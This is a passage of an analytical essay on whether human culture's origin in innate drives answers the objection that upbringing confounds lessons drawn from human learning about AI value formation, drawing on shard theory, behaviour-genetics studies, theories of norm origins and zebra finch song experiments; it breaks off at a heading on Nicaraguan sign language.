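# Does human culture's origin in innate drives answer the upbringing objection?

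## The comparison with human learning, the doubt about upbringing, and the reply

Developers of modern AI systems pick a training objective, a measure that scores the system's behaviour, rather than writing rules for everything the system should do. They then run an automatic procedure that repeatedly adjusts the system's internal numbers (its parameters) to improve the score. The objective can be as simple as guessing the next word in a piece of text, which is how a language model's training begins. Each poor guess leads to a small adjustment. No one enters a list of things for the finished system to care about, so any goals it ends up with come from the training, and the developers have to find out afterwards what they are.

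Researchers would like to know how a system's training objective relates to the goals it ends up with, preferably before anyone builds a system powerful enough for a mismatch to do serious harm. They have few cases to learn from. The most familiar is the human brain, which also learns from a signal and ends up caring about things. A column for the Association for Psychological Science compares parenthood to AI alignment, which means getting a system to pursue what people want from it. The column points out that people have always faced a similar problem, because they have intelligent, independent children who should share their values but may change or reject them.

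### Drives, rewards and values

Innate drives make some things feel good or bad to a person before any teaching. Examples are relief from pain, food when hungry and, on some accounts, being liked. A newborn cries from hunger and settles when fed without being taught to. Reward circuitry is the brain machinery that turns these drives into signals from which the rest of the brain learns. When a toddler touches a hot oven door, the pain changes how the toddler's brain rates oven doors, and the toddler doesn't touch the door next time. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, presents a version of this picture due to Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works from neuroscience. Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which starts out rather like a neural network with random parameters, and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem, which supplies the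 goals and reward signals. The learning subsystem could learn almost anything, and the steering subsystem determines what it does learn.

Learned values are what a person comes to care about through experience, such as a football club, a grandmother's way of making soup, or telling the truth. Philosophers of mind similarly distinguish learned values from innate ones. *Tribal value acquisition* separates "primary" rewards, which natural selection fixed because they tracked survival and reproduction, from the secondary values that learning builds on them. It adds that selection also shaped the mechanisms that build these secondary values. A child is therefore born with both drives and ways of learning from them, and the latter are easy to overlook when an argument mentions only drives.

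Learned values need not copy the signal that produced them. The chess program AlphaZero trained on a reward of plus one for a win, minus one for a loss and zero for a draw, yet it learned detailed preferences among positions far from a win or a loss. Similarly, a mother may know that a drug would feel wonderful and still refuse it because she cares about her children, without calculating her own future pleasure. Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, made the same point about language models in a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP. OpenAI's GPT-4 had been scored in training on how well it predicted text, but Pope thought this did not make good prediction its goal.

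### Turner and Pope's case for human evidence

Before 2022 the usual example was evolution. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, used it as a warning. He argued that natural selection "trained" humans on a single criterion, inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, how many copies of one's genes get into later generations, including through relatives), yet humans do not care about that criterion at all and, for example, use contraception. If the pattern holds for AI, a developer can infer very little from a training objective about the goals that will result.

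Pope and Alex Turner, a researcher then at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), thought this was the wrong example. Pope (2022), in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, an essay on which Turner gave comments, pointed out that natural selection never adjusted anybody's values. It adjusted genes, the genes built a learning process and a set of reward circuits, and these produced values within a single lifetime. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system with the full range of human mental abilities.) So the two relations to set side by side are these:

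- a person's learning process, reward circuitry and environment, leading to that person's learned values;
- an AI system's learning process, training objective and training data, leading to that system's learned values.

Pope gave five reasons for preferring this comparison, and they are not equally strong. The structural reason seems the best founded mechanically. AI training changes the system's cognition directly, as learning changes a brain, whereas selection changes cognition only indirectly, through the genome, which has far fewer parameters than even the neural networks of 2022. Pope also argued that billions of people have lived, each with slightly different circuitry and surroundings, while the human species evolved only once, so people also cover a wider range of possible learning processes. Researchers can observe human learning as it happens and sometimes intervene, whereas the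 selection pressures of the distant past are largely guesswork. The remaining reason concerns only evolution and adds nothing to what is known about people. No ancestral human had the concept of genetic fitness, so people could not have varied in how much they valued it, and selection can work only on what varies. Evolution's failure to make humans value genetic fitness is therefore less ominous.

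On these grounds Pope proposed giving evolution about 4 per cent of the weight in predictions about AI, and human learning about 60 per cent. One reader objected that this gives evolution too little weight. Evolution has produced minds that differ hugely in ability, the reader argued, while humans are all roughly as clever as one another, and the most worrying question about AI is what happens to a system's goals when its abilities grow far beyond ours. The objection is fair, since human learning provides little evidence on that question. But it doesn't undermine the comparison with human learning on the more basic question of how a signal gives rise to values.

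Pope and Turner offered an account they called shard theory to answer that question. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a short summary of their work, illustrates it with friendship. When someone sees a friend smile, their reward circuitry fires, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to that moment, such as the decision to tell a joke or visit the friend. After many such episodes, the person has a lasting inclination, or "shard", to spend time with the friend, which becomes active when the friend is near. On this account, a crude reward signal produces a lasting attachment to a particular person.

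In the AXRP interview, Pope also drew practical advice from the account, comparing two ways of reproducing a painting. A photograph captures every feature that the photographer thought to record. A second painter working in oils will get the details less exactly but may also reproduce the texture or smell of the paint, which nobody had thought to specify. Pope concluded that, since no one can specify human values completely, it is better to have AI systems form their values by a process as close as possible to the one that formed ours. Anyone following that advice has to know which parts of that process produced our values.

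### The doubt about upbringing

Culture means the beliefs, skills and norms that people learn from one another and that outlast any one person, such as an alphabet or a method of baking bread. A norm is a rule of conduct that members of a group follow, expect one another to follow, and enforce. Queueing for a bus is a norm because people do it, assume that others will, and give hard looks to anyone who pushes in.

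Every person whose reward circuitry has led to recognisably human values also grew up among people who already had such values and who spent years praising, scolding, explaining and setting an example. Perhaps this upbringing produced the values, and the same drives would have led to quite different ones without it. In that case, the existence of kind and honest adults is poor evidence of what crude reward signals produce. This is the upbringing confound (a confound is, loosely, a second influence that an observer may mistake for the one under study). Joachim Bartosik raised a version of it in the discussion under Pope's essay, writing that people learn human values from surroundings that earlier people influenced, so the observation that humans learn human values "doesn't tell us anything". Bartosik also noted that humanity had a long time to try out methods of teaching values, on learners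 who hardly changed over that time.

The doubt most weakens the argument from quantity. If all of the billions of people who have lived grew up with elders, adding another billion cases would not separate the effects of drives from those of upbringing. Some values also look hard to get from drives alone. In the same discussion, Wei Dai, another writer on AI risk, brought up the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who cares about the vast number of future lives that humanity might fail to bring about. The far future gives people no direct signals such as hunger or a friendly smile. Nora Belrose, defending Pope's side, replied that people needed thousands of years of cultural change even to form the idea of a long future that they might affect. This explanation is plausible, but it gives culture a large part in the result.

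Pope did not deny that other people matter. Pope's formula includes the environment alongside the reward circuitry, and in the AXRP interview Pope said that feedback from others helps determine which of their own wants people endorse. The confound threatens the narrower inference that simple reward signals gave rise to human values, so a simple training objective might do something comparable. Researchers can accept the analogy between child and machine and still reject this inference. Oliveira et al. (2025) propose that an AI system could acquire its values from a community as a child does, by observing how people there behave and inferring the rewards that would explain it. Research on how values develop is split in a similar way. *Cultural Incentive Learning* (Rigoli, 2025) sorts it into work on learning mechanisms such as reinforcement and work on the role of culture.

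A reader of Pope's essay tried to separate the influence of innate drives from that of upbringing with a thought experiment. Would a snake with human-level intelligence develop human values if it grew up in human society? Pope thought not, because it would lack human-like reward circuitry and would probably learn to value very different things from the same experiences. That seems right, and it counts against the view that upbringing is sufficient. But the doubt about upbringing concerns the opposite case, human drives without a human upbringing, and it would be unethical to test that on a child.

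### The reply in numbered premises

According to the regress objection, upbringing is itself a product of innate drives, however many generations removed. The adults who bring up a child got their norms from earlier adults, who got theirs from others before them. Far enough back, the chain reaches people who had no norms to inherit. They made whatever norms they handed on, and they had the same inborn likes and dislikes as people alive today.

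People usually make this reply in passing, in a line or two of a longer argument about something else. Part of its appeal comes from a thought that is common in this literature. *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*, a proposal for AI systems that learn from rewards somewhat as brains do, describes an adult's likes and dislikes as the result of a lifetime of updates "ultimately tracing to" calculations centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem, two old structures deep in the brain. The regress objection stretches that "ultimately" from one lifetime to the whole of human history. The following steps are a reconstruction, and someone who makes the reply casually might not sign up to each of them:

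1. Today's adults got their norms from earlier people, who got them from people earlier still, back to people who inherited none.
2. All of these people had the same innate drives as a child born today.
3. So culture is the product of those drives.
4. A product of the drives is not a rival cause to them.

Conclusion: upbringing does not confound the inference from innate drives to learned values.

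Premise 1 is hard to deny in outline, since there were no norms before there were creatures able to keep them. It is less clear that the chain ends in a definite group of founders rather than a long period of half-formed customs. The section on how norms begin among people who inherit none examines whether such founders could start norms at all, and what they would need to do so. Byrnes's view that people have an inborn drive to look good to those they respect becomes important there.

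Premise 2 is in tension with premise 1, because the further back we have to go to find people without norms, the less safely we can assume that they felt pleasure and pain at the same things as we do. The assumption seems safe for recent history. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope estimates that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution, even if only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learns becomes a lasting part of culture. Drives therefore hardly change over a few centuries. The section on earlier people's drives and on how children take up culture covers whether the same is true over the whole span that the regress needs.

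The same estimate is also a problem for premise 3. If the drives barely changed while culture changed enormously, the drives alone cannot explain why norms differ from one century to the next. Accumulation, accident or circumstance must also contribute. How serious the problem is depends on what "product" means. Bread is a product of hunger in the sense that people bake it because they get hungry, but nobody could work out from hunger alone whether a village bakes flatbread or sourdough. The regress objection needs a stronger sense, in which the drives determined, at least roughly, what norms people ended up with. Two sections test that claim. One covers whether inherited norms drift back towards inborn preferences as they pass from person to person, which would support the premise. The other covers how norms that no drive favours can persist, which would count against it.

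Someone who rejects the conclusion might still wonder what the appeal to upbringing achieves, since the elders' values also came from somewhere. The section on whether that appeal removes the question or moves it discusses this. The section after it covers AI systems, which receive human culture without human drives, so premise 2 doesn't apply to them.

Premise 4 is a claim about causes in general, and it could be false even if the whole historical story were true. Pope's own case against the evolutionary comparison gives some reason for unease about it. Pope argued that evolution could be set aside because, once we know a person's learning process, reward circuitry and environment, it has no further influence on that person's values. The nearer causes screen off the remote one. But a child's environment includes its upbringing, and the regress objection requires looking past that near cause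 to a remote one, the drives of people long dead.

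## Whether a cause produced by the same drives can still confound

Premise 4 of the regress objection holds that culture, as a product of innate drives, can't be a rival cause to them. To test this, we need to define confounders and mediators more strictly. A confounder influences both a supposed cause and its supposed effect, which can make the two correlate even if neither affects the other. For instance, primary-school children with bigger feet read better because they tend to be older and have had more lessons. A mediator is a step through which a cause produces its effect. Rain makes cars skid by making roads wet, so the skids are part of the harm rain does.

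The same wet road can be a mediator for one question and a source of confounding for another. Suppose a slow weather front brings heavy rain on Saturday and drizzle on Sunday. If we want to know how many crashes the front caused, the road surface is a mediator on both days. But to measure how dangerous Sunday's drizzle was, we have to allow for the water left over from Saturday. Where drizzle often follows heavy rain, a simple comparison of drizzly days with dry ones will overestimate the danger of drizzle, even though the leftover water also fell as rain.

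### The lineage and the child

For humanity as a whole, the regress objection assumes two routes from drives to values:

- innate drives → learned values
- innate drives → culture → learned values

The objection is right that culture is a mediator when the question is what human drives have led to over the history of the species. The norms people built along the way are part of the answer, so it would be a mistake to subtract them.

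For a single child, the diagram has to show the child's drives and the elders' drives separately:

- the child's drives → the child's values
- the elders' drives → the elders' culture → the child's values
- shared ancestry → the child's drives
- shared ancestry → the elders' drives

A child's drives do not cause the elders' culture. Babies do affect how their parents treat them, but the norms existed before the baby was born. So for any one child, culture is a separate input, though it always accompanies human drives because the child's ancestors passed on both. Strictly speaking, the confounder is the shared ancestry, and culture is the path by which it affects the child's values without going through the child's own drives.

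The regress objection's own premises create a problem for it. According to its first two premises, the elders' norms came from people with the same drives as the child. If this history is true, it explains why human drives and human upbringing always occur together, and their effects are hard to tell apart because they do. Premise 4 seems plausible only while "the drives" can mean both the kind of drives all humans have and the particular drives of one child.

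### An invented example

Some made-up numbers show how far apart the two questions can be. Let V be the strength of a person's concern for others, D the strength of the innate drives behind it, and C the culture in which the person grows up, which we take to be the previous generation's V. Suppose that

V = 0.2D + 0.6C.

If the first generation has ordinary human drives (D = 1) and no culture (C = 0), it reaches V = 0.2. Their children get 0.2 from their own drives and 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 from their parents, for a total of 0.32. The next generation reaches 0.392, and V keeps rising by smaller and smaller steps until it levels off at 0.5, where 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5.

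All of this concern traces back to drives. If D had been zero in every generation, V would have stayed at zero. Yet a learner with normal human drives but no elders reaches only 0.2. In the settled population, each person's 0.5 consists of 0.2 from their own drives, 0.12 from their parents' drives, 0.072 from their grandparents' and so on, so three-fifths of the total comes from other people's drives.

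Now take a learner with no such drives (D = 0) and bring it up in the settled culture. It gets 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, which is more than the lone human gets. But this result depends on the formula, which lets culture work on anybody. Perhaps children take up their elders' concern for others only because they already find approval pleasant and loneliness painful. (A later section covers the evidence on that dispute.) In that case a better formula might be

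V = 0.2D + 0.6DC,

in which culture has no effect without drives for it to work on. When D = 1 the two formulas are identical, so human history runs through the same 0.2, 0.32 and 0.392 to the same 0.5. They part ways only for a learner without the drives:

| Learner | First formula | Second formula |
|---|---|---|
| Human drives, settled culture | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Human drives, no culture | 0.2 | 0.2 |
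| No drives, settled culture | 0.3 | 0 |

We therefore can't determine from human data alone which formula is right. Even the unethical experiment of bringing up a child without elders wouldn't settle it, because both formulas give 0.2. Small differences between people might help a little, since someone with D = 0.9 in the settled culture would reach 0.48 on the first formula and 0.45 on the second. But nobody can measure a person's drives on such a scale, and a rule that fits people between 0.9 and 1.1 might still be badly wrong at zero. The zero case matters for AI systems because they learn from human culture without having human drives.

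The second formula also makes it pointless to ask how much of the settled 0.5 comes from drives and how much from culture, because the last 0.3 needs both. Uchiyama, Spicer and Muthukrishna (2020), in *Cultural Evolution of Genetic Heritability*, describe a real example. Most animals have a working gene, GLO, for making vitamin C. In humans, as in other apes and monkeys, the gene is inactive, and fruit in the diet made up for it. Sailors who went to sea without fruit got scurvy. A ship's doctor might blame the missing fruit and a geneticist the inactive gene, but neither alone would have made anyone ill. Uchiyama and colleagues call this the causal locus problem. When one change breaks a system that depends on many things, people attribute the whole outcome to that change.

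### How geneticists handle the same problem

Genetics has a close parallel to premise 4. Parents give their children both genes and a home, and the parents' own genes influence the home. *Estimation of Parental Effects Using Polygenic Scores* (Balbona, Kim and Keller, 2021) uses the example of educated parents, who pass on genes that favour long schooling and also tend to provide a home that favours it. A researcher who finds that certain genes correlate with long schooling may therefore be measuring the effect of the home.

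The two can be separated because, at most places in the genome, a parent has two copies of the DNA and chance decides which one a child inherits. The copy the child doesn't inherit can't act inside the child's body. If it still predicts how the child turns out, the link must run through the parents or through something else that goes with their genes.

Kong, Thorleifsson and colleagues (2018), in *The nature of nurture*, used this lottery to study 21,637 Icelanders born between 1940 and 1983. Their polygenic score added up 618,762 small genetic differences, each weighted by how strongly it was associated with years of schooling in earlier research. They calculated one score from the copies each person had inherited and another from the copies the parents had not passed on. An increase of one standard deviation in the inherited score was associated with 0.223 standard deviations more schooling,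 compared with 0.067 for the uninherited score, about 30 per cent as large. Kong and colleagues called the influence of these uninherited genes genetic nurture. Fathers' and mothers' uninherited genes predicted schooling almost equally well, which suggests that the influence did not happen in the womb.

The direct effect, meaning what the inherited genes do in the person who has them, is the difference between the two figures, 0.157. The share of variation that a score explains depends on the square of its effect, so correcting the effect from 0.223 to 0.157 roughly halves that share, from 4.98 to 2.45 per cent of the variation in schooling.

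Genetic nurture is as much a product of genes as culture is a product of drives in the regress objection, and the child even carries some of the same genes. Geneticists treat it as a bias in estimates of what genes do, although by the logic of premise 4 it could not be one. *Genetic associations with educational fields*, a study of what people choose to study, describes such associations as including real environmental effects, but still treats those effects as confounders in estimates of direct effects. This is because a direct effect is how much this child's schooling would differ if the child had inherited a different copy and everything else, including the parents, had stayed the same. Using 0.223 instead of 0.157 would overstate that difference by about 40 per cent. In the invented example, treating the settled 0.5 as the result of one person's drives would be the same mistake on a larger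 scale.

### Later corrections

Later work has cast doubt on whether genetic nurture reflects nurture. One difficulty is that people tend to have children with partners of similar education. A mother's uninherited genes therefore correlate with the genes the child got from the father, and can predict the child's schooling even if the home has no influence. Kong and colleagues allowed for this and attributed about three-quarters of the 0.067 to nurture.

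Nivard, Belsky and colleagues (2024), in *More than nature and nurture, indirect genetic effects on children’s academic achievement*, ran a harder test, using school test results from 37,117 Norwegian sets of mother, father and child. Some of the parents had a brother or sister in the data, so the researchers could compare cousins. Two sisters share a family background but inherit different genes. If a mother's genes help her children through what she does at home, then the sister with the higher genetic score should have children who do better than their own genes would predict. Baier and Lyngstad, who both worked on the study, report in *Social Background Effects on Educational Outcomes* (2024) that this difference between siblings was small and not statistically significant. They say the study was big enough to detect an effect of the size that earlier research had found. The siblings'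 average score mattered more, which suggests that the cause is something whole extended families share, which might be money, a neighbourhood, or several generations of educated people marrying one another. Nobody has identified it, and Baier and Lyngstad acknowledge that the result is puzzling because studies that look directly at grandparents' social position find that it hardly matters.

These results don't show that parents make no difference. *More than nature and nurture?* (2023), a list of questions and answers about the study, says that it can't detect any kind of parenting that is unrelated to genes for schooling, and that there is probably a lot of it. Another Norwegian study, *Understanding indirect assortative mating and its intergenerational consequences for educational attainment* (Sunde, Eilertsen and Torvik, 2025), suggests a larger role for the home. It compared twins, siblings,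 partners and children in 212,070 extended families, and attributed 62 per cent of the resemblance in schooling between parents and children to inherited genes, 16 per cent to a direct influence of the parents' education, and 23 per cent to other environmental influences that run in families. When the researchers assumed that people choose partners on education itself, and not on things associated with it, almost all of the resemblance came out as genetic. That model fitted the data much worse, but it shows how much such percentages depend on assumptions about how people choose partners.

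For premise 4, it doesn't matter much whether the extra influence comes from parents reading bedtime stories or from four generations of well-connected relatives. Either way, the simple correlation between a child's genes and schooling includes effects that the child's genes did not cause. Tan, Jayashankar and colleagues (2025), in *Family-GWAS reveals effects of environment and mating on genetic associations*, combined data from 16 groups of people of European ancestry. They found that common genetic differences explained about 14 per cent of the variation in schooling when estimated in the usual way, but about 7 per cent when they counted only direct effects. They think partner choice is the main reason for the gap.

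The size of the problem also varies greatly between traits. For performance on cognitive tests, Tan and colleagues got almost the same figure by both methods, and *Genetic associations with educational fields* found no significant difference between direct and ordinary estimates for the subjects people choose. Research on mental health, which is perhaps nearer to values than exam results are, has had mixed results. The *Annual Research Review* describes several studies that found no genetic nurture for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) or neuroticism, and one in which parents' genes indirectly explained 14 per cent of the variation in eight-year-olds' depressive symptoms. So a cause that shares its origin with the one under study sometimes distorts the result badly and sometimes hardly at all, and researchers have to measure how much it does, although Premise 4 implies that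 they needn't.

Geneticists can separate the effects of a child's genes from those of the child's upbringing because chance determines which copy of each gene a parent passes on. Whether a child has elders isn't randomly assigned, so the same method can't separate the effects of a child's drives from the effects of having been brought up at all.

### What heritability leaves out

Behaviour genetics offers evidence about how much upbringing matters, though it may not settle the question. Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a population that is associated with genetic differences between them. Baier and Lyngstad summarise decades of twin research in three rules of thumb: all human behavioural traits are heritable to some degree, the home that siblings share matters less than genes do, and a good deal of variation comes from neither. Soon after shard theory appeared,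 an evolutionary psychologist used findings like these to argue against it. The critic argued that political, religious and moral values are all moderately heritable and often show little influence of the shared home. Heritability also tends to rise between childhood and adulthood, whereas it ought to fall if genes merely set up a few simple drives at birth and experience shaped everything else.

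The argument about age is weaker than it looks. If people differ slightly in what they innately enjoy, they will drift over the years towards the friends, jobs and opinions that suit them, which is consistent with a theory in which values grow out of drives. But the small effect of the shared home is evidence against one version of the upbringing confound, in which each set of parents instils its own values in its children.

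The twin evidence doesn't count against the version that concerns us, because twin studies nearly always compare families within one society. The children go to similar schools, speak the same language and hear from all sides that they mustn't hit people. Anything all the families have in common adds nothing to the differences between people, or to the share of those differences that researchers attribute to the environment. The "shared home" effect is the effect of growing up in one home rather than the one next door, so we can't infer from it what growing up with no elders at all would do.

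Suppose that people's drives in the invented example vary a little around D = 1, for purely genetic reasons, and that everyone grows up in the settled culture. On the first formula, each person's V is 0.3 plus 0.2D. All the differences in V between people come from D, so V is 100 per cent heritable, although the culture supplies 0.3 of the average person's 0.5. Without the culture, the average would drop to 0.2, but heritability would still be 100 per cent.

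Cooking is a real case with the same structure. Uchiyama and colleagues note that humans have jaws too weak and guts too short to live without cooked food, and have no genes for making fire. We depend on a skill that we learn from other people. Yet in a village where everyone cooks, cooking explains none of the differences in how well fed people are.

Heritability can also change without any change in genes. Uchiyama and colleagues argue that skin cancer should be most heritable where the sun is strong, skin colour varies widely and people have similar habits. Once sunscreen and hats spread among the fair-skinned, as they did in Australia, skin colour makes less difference to who gets cancer, and heritability should fall. They say that nobody seems to have tested this prediction, but the principle behind it is well established. A trait's heritability is specific to a given population at a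 given time. So a figure of 40 per cent for political values, say, doesn't mean that genes account for 40 per cent of any one person's politics.

We could learn more by comparing societies than by comparing neighbours. If the culture stood at 0.5 in one society and 0.3 in another, people with the same drives would average 0.5 in the first and 0.38 in the second, and we could calculate from that gap that culture has a weight of 0.6. But in the invented example, every lineage with D = 1 ends up at 0.5 wherever it starts. Two old societies with the same drives could stay different only if something besides those drives had shaped their cultures, and that would also cast doubt on premise 3.

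## How norms begin among people who inherit none

The invented example in the last section assumed that a first generation with no culture would develop some concern for others. The regress objection similarly assumes that founders who inherited no norms could develop some from their drives.

Kindness alone wouldn't be enough to start a norm, because people also have to enforce it, and enforcement is the hardest part to explain. A mother who feeds her hungry child isn't following a norm, and neither is a whole village of such mothers if nobody minds when one of them stops.

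### Sympathy and approval

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes proposes four kinds of inborn social reward. Which one a person gets depends on whether they feel that the other person is a friend or an enemy, and on whether the other person is thinking about them at the time.

| | The other person is thinking of something else | The other person is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: their happiness feels good to me and their suffering feels bad | Approval Reward: it feels good if they think well of me and bad if they think badly of me |
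| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: their suffering feels good to me | Provocation Reward: picking a fight with them feels good |

Byrnes suggests that all four come from one circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and describes it in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). The circuit has to overcome an awkward problem. The hardwired parts of the brain can respond to pain or a sudden noise, but they contain no concept of a broken promise. People learn such concepts during their lives, and no gene could specify in advance how a particular brain will store them. Yet a friend's distress over a broken promise somehow sets off an inborn reaction. Byrnes's explanation runs as follows:

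1. Simple detectors in the brainstem respond to a human face, voice or way of walking. With learning, the mere thought of an absent person comes to trigger the same response.
2. For a fraction of a second, this response turns attention away from one's own bodily sensations. Any feeling that the brain represents at that instant is therefore likely to be one that it associates with the other person.
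3. The brain has already learned from its own experience which of these representations go with pleasure and which with displeasure, so it can register how the other person seems to feel.
4. If the other person is a friend, their pleasure produces a positive reward signal and their displeasure a negative one. For an enemy, the signs are reversed.
5. Bodily arousal, which rises when an encounter seems important, strengthens the signal. A boss's frown therefore hurts more than a neighbour's.

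We learn to want approval because eye contact sets off the detectors strongly, and someone who makes eye contact with us is usually thinking about us. Many of the strongest rewards therefore come when a friend is pleased with us in particular.

The circuit is a hypothesis. Byrnes calls this part of the theory much more speculative than the rest, and doesn't know where the cells that mark people as friends or enemies might be. The latest version, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), still has "a sketch" in its title. Byrnes cites an experiment in which rats freed trapped rats only if they were on friendly terms with them, but adds that the behaviour may have a simpler explanation, such as an inborn liking for the squeak of a happy rat. However, answering the regress objection requires only that the founders cared how their companions were doing and what their companions thought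 of them, whatever the mechanism.

Sympathy Reward would have given people without inherited norms some reason to help one another, but it also gives people a reason to look away from suffering, since that stops the bad feeling too. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward helps prevent this, because people enjoy the thought that others would admire their compassion. Approval Reward can also lead people to value almost any rule. If someone we look up to values honesty or baggy jeans, we start to find them attractive too. This makes it easier to see how norms could start, but harder to predict from the drives what the norms will be.

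### The starting problem for enforcement

Byrnes at first explained why people enforce norms as a by-product of the wish for approval. People whose friends admire honesty can please them by being honest, and also by scolding liars, because that shows they are on their friends' side.

A reader noticed that this explanation works only if the friends already know what scolding means. Suppose Carol is the first person ever to scold a liar. Her friend Doris has never seen anyone punish a person for breaking a rule, so she has no reason to conclude that Carol loves honesty. She may just think Carol is bad-tempered. Carol can't expect approval for scolding, so if approval is all she wants, she won't do it. Nobody else will either, and no one will ever see the examples they would need to learn what scolding means. The reader concluded that the wish for approval could keep enforcement going, but that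 something else must have started it. Sympathy for victims might explain why people first punished harmful acts, but not why they also punish harmless ones, such as wearing the wrong clothes.

Byrnes replied that the first punishments had nothing to do with norms. If one sister wants pizza for dinner, the other wants sushi, and their parents will buy only one, each sister makes the other's evening worse. Even with no one watching, they begin to feel like enemies, get angry and perhaps try to hurt each other.

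Quarrels like this are common, so everyone learns that people get angry with those who do things they dislike. Anger becomes a sign of what a person values, so when Carol gets angry with a liar, Doris can infer that Carol cares about honesty. Carol knows that Doris will infer this, and looks forward to her approval. She may even make herself angrier than she would otherwise be.

This breaks the circle, because the first angry people were defending their own interests and needed no approval. It can also explain why people punish harmless acts, which they would start doing once they had learned to read anger. But Byrnes hasn't worked out how a conflict of interest turns a friend into an enemy in the brain, and the reader accepted the answer with that reservation. Carol's anger is also not yet a norm. She is enforcing something that Doris likes, and another person might enforce the opposite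 to please somebody else. A group gets a common rule only if many of its members dislike the same thing or look up to the same people. Early norms were therefore most likely about things that nearly everyone minds, such as being hit or robbed. Punishing others can also leave the punisher worse off, and a later section covers models of how punishment keeps a norm in place despite that.

The answer may also require a lot of people with little or no language, because Carol has to anticipate what Doris will conclude. *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* concerns deaf adults in Nicaragua who grew up without a sign language and communicate with hearing people through gestures of their own. They had watched people interact all their lives, but this hadn't taught them that others can believe something false. Working out what someone is angry about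 is probably easier than understanding false beliefs, so the finding is only a reason for caution.

Some researchers think people have inborn mechanisms specifically for norms. Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes this "norm system" as mechanisms for learning local rules, obeying them and punishing people who break them. Founders who had this system wouldn't need to learn what punishment means. But natural selection could hardly have favoured mechanisms for learning norms before there were any norms to learn, so the system probably explains later people better than it explains the founders.

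### Approval as plain reinforcement

In 2023 a philosopher argued that norms could spread without any such mechanism, through social reinforcement. In reinforcement, an animal repeats what has turned out well and drops what has turned out badly. Many species learn this way, so our ancestors could almost certainly do it before they had norms. On this account, people pass on norms through approval and disapproval, which work as rewards and punishments. A grunt or a cry would be enough to express either, so the process could have begun before language.

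Learning from other people's reactions is safer than learning from the consequences of a mistake. A child who eats a poisonous mushroom may die, whereas a scolding only upsets the child. Disapproval is also immediate. A farmer who sows badly gets a poor crop months later and can't tell whether the cause was the sowing, the seed or the weather, but an experienced neighbour can object while the farmer is still sowing.

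The account doesn't require an inborn wish for approval either. A contented caregiver tends to bring food, warmth and gentle handling, while an angry one makes loud, unpleasant noises. An infant could learn these associations and come to value the caregiver's pleasure for its own sake. Byrnes's theory casts doubt on this because it implies that people soon lose a learned desire when its object no longer predicts any inborn reward. Adults who buy their own food should then stop caring what their mothers think, but many still care. In a small band that shared its food, however, approval would have kept bringing meals and protection for life, so the desire might never have faded.

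This disagreement matters for premise 1 because even people who inherited no norms had mothers. If infants learn to value approval from whoever feeds them, part of what looks like an innate drive is already a result of upbringing. Tracing norms back to their beginning would then lead to people who had no norms but had still been shaped partly by upbringing.

The philosopher argues that approval could teach something useful even before there were norms worth teaching and adults who could be trusted to teach them. This argument relies on work by Kim Sterelny, who argues that our ancestors were cooperating as early as 1.8 million years ago, for example by hunting together. Hunters who have made a kill are all present when they divide the meat, so they can see who takes too much and leaves less for the rest. Weapons make it risky for even the strongest to bully the others. Hunters can resent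 getting less meat than they expected without having any idea of fairness. Parents therefore have good reason to scold a greedy child before the other hunters lose patience, and the child has good reason to listen.

As in Byrnes's answer, enforcement begins with people looking after their own interests. In the hunting case, everyone also objects to the same act, so their separate grievances could grow into a common rule. This makes it a better model of a first norm than the sisters' quarrel. But the account counts any regular pattern of behaviour as a norm, even if nobody expects it of others, which makes the origin of norms easier to explain. It is also only a story about how norms could have begun, with no direct evidence that they did. If Sterelny's date is relevant, the process started long before our species existed, which makes premise 2 harder to defend.

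### Songs from untaught finches

Researchers can't raise children without elders, but they have done something similar with birds. Young male zebra finches learn to sing by copying adult males. A male that grows up without hearing song still sings, but its notes are often drawn out or stuttered and its rhythm is irregular. Feher, Wang and colleagues (2009), in *De novo establishment of wild-type song culture in the zebra finch*, tested what would happen if such birds became the teachers.

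They isolated 17 males from day 30 until at least day 120 and compared their songs with those of 52 normally raised birds. They then housed 13 young males, one at a time, with an isolate as the only tutor. Tutor and pupil were unrelated, so the pupil couldn't have inherited the tutor's peculiarities. Four of these pupils later became tutors themselves, and the lines of teaching continued for up to five generations, with eight more pupils in all.

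The pupils copied nearly all of their tutors' syllables but made systematic changes. They reproduced short syllables accurately and shortened those longer than about 230 milliseconds. One pupil cut a syllable from 367 milliseconds to 243. When a tutor used one syllable far too often, the pupils used it less. On a scale summarising the song's sound from moment to moment, the isolates averaged 1.3 and the normally raised birds −0.4. The first pupils averaged 0.3. Later ones averaged 0.03, and their difference from normal song was no longer statistically significant.

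The evidence that song kept improving after the first pupils is weaker. Most of the change happened in one step, and in a direct comparison, earlier and later pupils differed significantly on only one of three measures, how long a sound stays the same. On that measure, the later pupils still hadn't reached normal song. Feher and colleagues also put one isolate male and three females in a soundproofed old refrigerator and let them breed. His descendants' songs also moved towards normal over a few generations, but this was a single colony, and the researchers could judge the change only qualitatively.

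They described the process with an equation much like the one in the invented example:

pupil's song = biological contribution + *c* × tutor's song + other influences

Here *c* measures how closely pupils follow their tutors, and the researchers estimated it at 0.86. If *c* were 1, copying errors would pile up and songs could drift without limit. Because it is below 1, each generation's own tendencies pull the song back towards the same region.

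Ofer Tchernichovski, one of the researchers, said in a City College of New York announcement that "culture appears to be encoded in the birds". That fits the regress objection, since no outsider taught the finches normal song. But a finch that grows up alone never sings it, despite having the same kind of genes, because normal song takes a line of birds, each learning from the one before. The experiment therefore supports both the regress objection's account of history and the doubt about upbringing, since anyone who studied only normally raised finches would overestimate what one bird can do by itself.

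### A new sign language in Nicaragua

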